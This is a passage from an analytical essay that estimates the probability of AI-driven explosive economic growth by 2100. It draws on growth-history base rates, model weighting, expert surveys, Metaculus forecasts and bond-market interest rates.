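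A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might also leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. AI could keep getting better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making AI training more efficient, without improving much at nursing or construction. However, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest automation elsewhere could be enough for explosive growth. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation shows what is possible under the paper's equations, but the executives' answers suggest that most firms have barely begun automating.

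The lack of a visible acceleration is weak evidence that the feedback is below the threshold at which AI research becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI research could cross this threshold before anyone saw progress speed up. Fast progress wouldn't prove that the threshold had been crossed either, because it could come from other sources, such as more computing power.

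### How much evidence is enough

Strong direct evidence should outweigh any base rate, but the base rate determines how strong the evidence has to be. The table starts from the two estimates for the next century under Jeffreys' prior.

| Starting chance of a transition | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% | Chance after a ratio of 10 | Chance after a ratio of 10,000 |
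|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (counting years) | 47 | 420 | 18% | 99.5% |
| 46% (counting doublings) | 1.2 | 11 | 89% | 99.99% |

If world growth passed 15% and kept rising for several years, both forecasters would be nearly certain of a transition, despite using different clocks. The evidence from 2026 is much weaker. Even if it were ten times as likely in a world heading for a transition as in one that was not, which is generous given the results from firms, the two forecasters would still put the probability of a transition at 18% and 89%.

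Erdil and Besiroglu trust their growth theory partly because it explains why growth accelerated in the past. A forecaster who has already used that acceleration to set a base rate would count the same evidence twice by also giving the theory credit for explaining it. The cost of an AI worker, the share of tasks that AI can do and the strength of feedback in AI research are separate evidence, because researchers can measure them without knowing how fast the world economy grew before 1800.

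## From the historical record to a probability for this century

A forecaster who is unsure which model of growth is right can average the models' forecasts, weighting each model by the probability that it is right. To get the probability of explosive growth by 2100, they multiply each model's weight by the chance of explosive growth under that model, then add up the results.

The table does this for two imaginary forecasters, with numbers that are all illustrative. "Steady or slowing growth" covers roughly what Davidson calls the standard story, which ranges from a significant slowdown by 2100 to a rise to about 4% a year.

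| Model | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Weight (open-minded forecaster) | Points added | Weight (sceptic) | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or slowing growth | 1% | 50% | 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Episodic | 25% | 35% | 8.8 | 15% | 3.8 |
| Hyperbolic | 80% | 15% | 12.0 | 5% | 4.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 21% | 100% | 9% |

Both forecasters consider steady or slowing growth the most likely model, and both would put the probability of explosive growth at 1% if they relied on it alone. Their weighted averages are much higher because the other two models make explosive growth far more likely. More than half of the open-minded forecaster's 21% comes from the hyperbolic model, even though it has the smallest weight. Moving one percentage point of weight from steady growth to the hyperbolic model raises the average by 0.8 points, while moving it to the episodic model raises the average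 by only about 0.2.

The 80% is based on starting the hyperbolic model from the actual growth rate of about 3%, which puts the median date for explosive growth around 2075. The other 20% covers the chance that the acceleration runs late or hits a limit first. The 1% covers surprises that the steady-growth model leaves out.

The models must not overlap. If the economy has no faster growth mode left, growth will be steady or slowing, so that possibility belongs in the first row and should not also reduce the 25% in the second. The same is true if falling birth rates have permanently broken the feedback loop behind the hyperbolic model.

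### Where the 25% comes from

Under the episodic model, the chance of explosive growth depends on the chance of another jump in growth by 2100 and the chance that the jump is at least tenfold.

At 3% growth, the economy would double 3.2 times in the 74 years left until 2100. With Jeffreys' prior and two past transitions, the chance of another by then is 37% if time is measured in doublings of the economy and 1.5% if it is measured in calendar years. Over a full century, the chances would be 46% and 2.1%.

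The earlier tests of the two clocks suggest how to weight them. If history starts 50,000 years ago, the dates of the two transitions favour doublings by about 16 to 1. The wait since 1820 favours calendar years by nearly 4 to 1. A forecaster who began with even odds would end up at about 4 to 1 for doublings, or 80%. The tests share some data, so this is only a rough guide. The weighted average is then:

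0.8 × 37% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 30%

The size of the jump needs a separate estimate, even though the earlier count included only rises of at least tenfold. Growth became about 80 times faster with farming and nearly 30 times faster with industry. With the same eras, a threefold threshold would also have given two transitions, and therefore the same 37%. That figure can't be right for both thresholds unless jumps between threefold and tenfold never happen, so it is safer to treat it as the chance of a jump of at least threefold.

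Both past jumps passed the tenfold mark. Jeffreys' prior for a proportion adds half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so the chance that the next jump will also pass that mark is (2 + ½)/(2 + 1), or 83%. Multiplying 30% by 83% gives 25%.

Two jumps are very weak evidence about the size of a third. Suppose that jump sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the forecaster starts with no idea of its centre or width. After seeing one 80-fold jump and one 30-fold jump, they should be 90% confident that the next change will leave growth between a fifth of its present rate, which would be a slowdown, and more than 10,000 times that rate.

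The 83% is probably too high, because people tend to call a change in growth a transition only if it was very large. The spread of electricity came with a much smaller rise in growth, and nobody counts it as a transition alongside farming. Hanson's forecasts depend even more on assuming that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. In a passage that Cold Takes quotes, he considers a "slow" new mode in which output doubles every two years. Even that would be explosive growth, at 41% a year. Karnofsky thinks this kind of extrapolation is a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern.

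A jump that starts before 2100 might not finish until after it. In Hanson's preferred fit, the switch to industry took almost half of the old doubling time, and the same fraction of today's doubling time would be about 11 years. Allowing for that delay lowers the 25% to about 22%. Giving the two clocks equal weight lowers it more, to 16%. The open-minded forecaster's total would then be 18% instead of 21%.

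### How far the record moves different readers

Davidson calls his own reading of the growth record the "ignorance story". Based on the two trends alone, he would neither confidently rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. Growth has risen a great deal before, nobody fully understands why, and he thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. This view fits the table's method but does not determine the weights, so the forecasters at 21% and 9% could both hold it.

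Paul Christiano sums up the lesson of history as "maybe, maybe not". He still considers this a very important update for anyone who strongly expects the future to resemble the recent past. In the illustration, going from 1% to 21% multiplies the odds by about 27. He also dismisses most arguments that this century can't be special because most centuries aren't, based on the same lesson. He thinks further acceleration is the single most likely outcome, though no specific outcome is very likely. In practice, this mainly means he pays attention to what is happening in technology.

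Garfinkel accepts the logic of extrapolating from the long record but says it changes his view only a little. The economy has changed so much in 10,000 years that he would be surprised if one simple equation described the whole period. He puts the chance of at least one further jump at more than 50%. That estimate has no deadline and assumes that the episodic model is right, so the probability for this century could be much lower. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a faster mode exists. If it does, the calculation above gives a 25% chance of explosive growth by 2100, so the overall chance is 15%.

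Roodman compares his view of growth to the idea of black swans, rare events with enormous effects. He argues that someone who expects stagnation should still give the hyperbolic model a little weight, and that even a tiny weight makes expected future output infinite. In a finite example, output has a 99% chance of growing 2% a year, which would bring it to about 4.3 times today's level in 2100, and a 1% chance of reaching 10,000 times today's level. The probability-weighted average is then about 104 times today's level.

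Expected output is infinite whether Roodman's hyperbolic model gets a weight of 1% or 50%. This is a good reason to take extreme outcomes seriously when planning, but it tells us little about how probable they are. The probability of explosive growth does depend on the weight, and moving one percentage point from steady growth to the hyperbolic model would raise a 1% probability of explosive growth only to 1.8%.

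Karnofsky's best guess is that the data fit continuous acceleration in growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. He also considers how much of his wider case, that this could be the most important century in history, would still hold if better data showed otherwise. Roodman's projection would lose its support. The argument that AI could cause explosive growth would be somewhat weaker, but it rests mainly on standard growth theory.

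We can use the table to roughly quantify "somewhat weaker". If the open-minded forecaster moved all 15 points of weight from the hyperbolic model to the episodic one, the total probability would fall by more than a third, from 21% to 13%. Explosive growth would still be a serious possibility, as Karnofsky claims.

### Estimates from 2021 to 2023

Some published estimates combine the growth record with views about AI. In a 2021 blog post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the probability that advanced AI will drive explosive growth this century at 10% or more. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by about 20% to 30% a year. In a draft report, she put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson wrote his report partly to check whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such high figures, and concluded that it did not.

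Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. To get an overall forecast, we multiply this by the chance that such AI is developed. Davidson's work on priors gave a central estimate of about 20% for human-level AI by 2100, which would make the overall forecast 10%. A chance of 80% would make it 40%. Most of the difference between these forecasts therefore comes from the chance of developing the AI, about which past growth transitions provide no direct evidence.

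By contrast, the older survey of economists that Davidson cites suggests that explosive growth is unlikely. The mean forecast for growth in output per person was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Davidson notes that bell curves fit the experts' answers well and imply a chance of explosive growth far below 1%. For example, a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation gives a 0.3% chance that growth averages at least 5.1%, the average that a final decade of explosive growth would produce.

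But as Davidson points out, the survey did not ask the economists about such unlikely outcomes, so the 0.3% comes only from the shape of the curve. He also objects that the economists have limited expertise in such long forecasts and that the survey did not mention anything that might cause an acceleration.

### Surveys and forecasts from 2025 and 2026

A newer survey addresses some of these complaints. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The participants included 69 economists (almost all recruited for their work on AI or on growth and technology), 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

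Participants forecast growth in American GDP, overall and in three scenarios for AI. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows the median forecasts for average annual growth between 2045 and 2049.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
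|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Even in the rapid scenario, every group's median is far below 30%. The researchers also pooled the participants' probability distributions to show how much they disagreed. For economists in the rapid scenario, the pooled distribution gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% in the late 2040s. For AI experts, the corresponding threshold is 10%, where the researchers capped the distribution to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. Some experts forecast growth well above the cap, so the pooled results can't be used to distinguish a chance of 11% growth from a chance of 30% growth, and Davidson's complaint about neglected tails still applies.

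The survey also covers only the United States and ends in 2050, leaving out about two thirds of the period to 2100. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this cannot correct for every difference between those who answered and those who did not.

The economists' explanations are as useful as their forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that many expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. For a forecaster who already gives steady growth a large weight for that reason, the survey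 is not wholly independent support.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes stems more from differing views of what capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views of how fast AI will improve. Faster progress in AI would therefore not resolve this disagreement by itself. Many economists would still expect growth of about 3.5% in conditions where Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

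Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks them directly about world growth. The answers come from copies of its pages made between October 2025 and June 2026.

| Question | Median forecast or probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will GWP first exceed its previous peak by 30% within a year? | January 2055 | 114 |
| When will GWP growth first exceed 6%? | January 2053 | 37 |
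| What will be the highest GWP growth in any year this century? | 11.3% | 52 |
| Will GWP grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI? | 58% | 174 |
| How fast will GWP be growing five years after human-level AI? | 6.0% | 35 |

The first answer comes from Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), and the fourth from its *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). The others come from related questions listed on the page for Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* The questions use single years, so a brief surge would count. The first question at least excludes rebounds from a recession, because output has to exceed its previous peak.

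These forecasts contradict one another. If there is an even chance of 30% growth by 2055, the median for the highest growth this century can't be as low as 11.3%. On the question page that Barnett (2020) wrote, the range around a slightly earlier median of 11.2% ran from 7.2% to 30.1%. If this range covers the middle half of the forecast, as ranges on the site usually do, it implies about a 25% chance that growth will exceed 30% in some year this century. That is close to the open-minded forecaster's 21%, but the agreement isn't confirmation, because the same site also implies a chance of more than 50%. Different people answered the different questions, and most will wait decades to learn whether they were right.

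### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates might be a better guide to expectations than surveys, because investors have money at stake. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save today, and so do people who fear that AI will kill them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to attract savings, so either belief should raise real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation).

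In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this argument to 30- to 50-year real interest rates, which were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of fast growth.

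A simple calculation shows how large the effect should be. Suppose explosive growth would make investors so rich that an extra dollar would mean almost nothing to them. A bond repaid after that point would be nearly worthless to them, as if the borrower had defaulted. They would therefore want about one extra percentage point of interest for each 1% yearly chance of explosive growth. The table spreads each forecast's probability evenly over the years it covers.

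| Forecast of explosive growth | Chance each year | Extra real interest |
|---|---|---|
| 9% by 2100 | 0.13% | about 0.1 points |
| 21% by 2100 | 0.32% | about 0.3 points |
| 50% by 2055 | 2.4% | about 2.4 points |

In May 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* reported that the American real interest rate for five to ten years ahead was about 2%. An extra 2.4 points for explosive growth would be more than the whole rate, so investors in this simple model could not share the Metaculus forecast for 2055 unless they thought most of the risk was more than ten years away. An extra 0.3 points would be hard to notice, because many other things affect interest rates. Low rates are evidence against explosive growth arriving soon, but they barely count against a 21% chance by 2100.

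Even this conclusion depends on rates rising when investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the falls mean good news about AI made investors expect slightly slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

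Andrews and Farboodi also discuss why yields might fall even when investors expect faster growth. The gains from AI might go mainly to people who own shares, while the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to become poorer. Wealthy people might save most of their gains and buy safe bonds, or faster growth might make government debt safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

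In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Maresca advises caution in using long-term bond yields to measure what markets expect from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers are also debating how AI will affect interest rates. If faster expected growth could push rates either up or down, low rates have a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly change the forecast.
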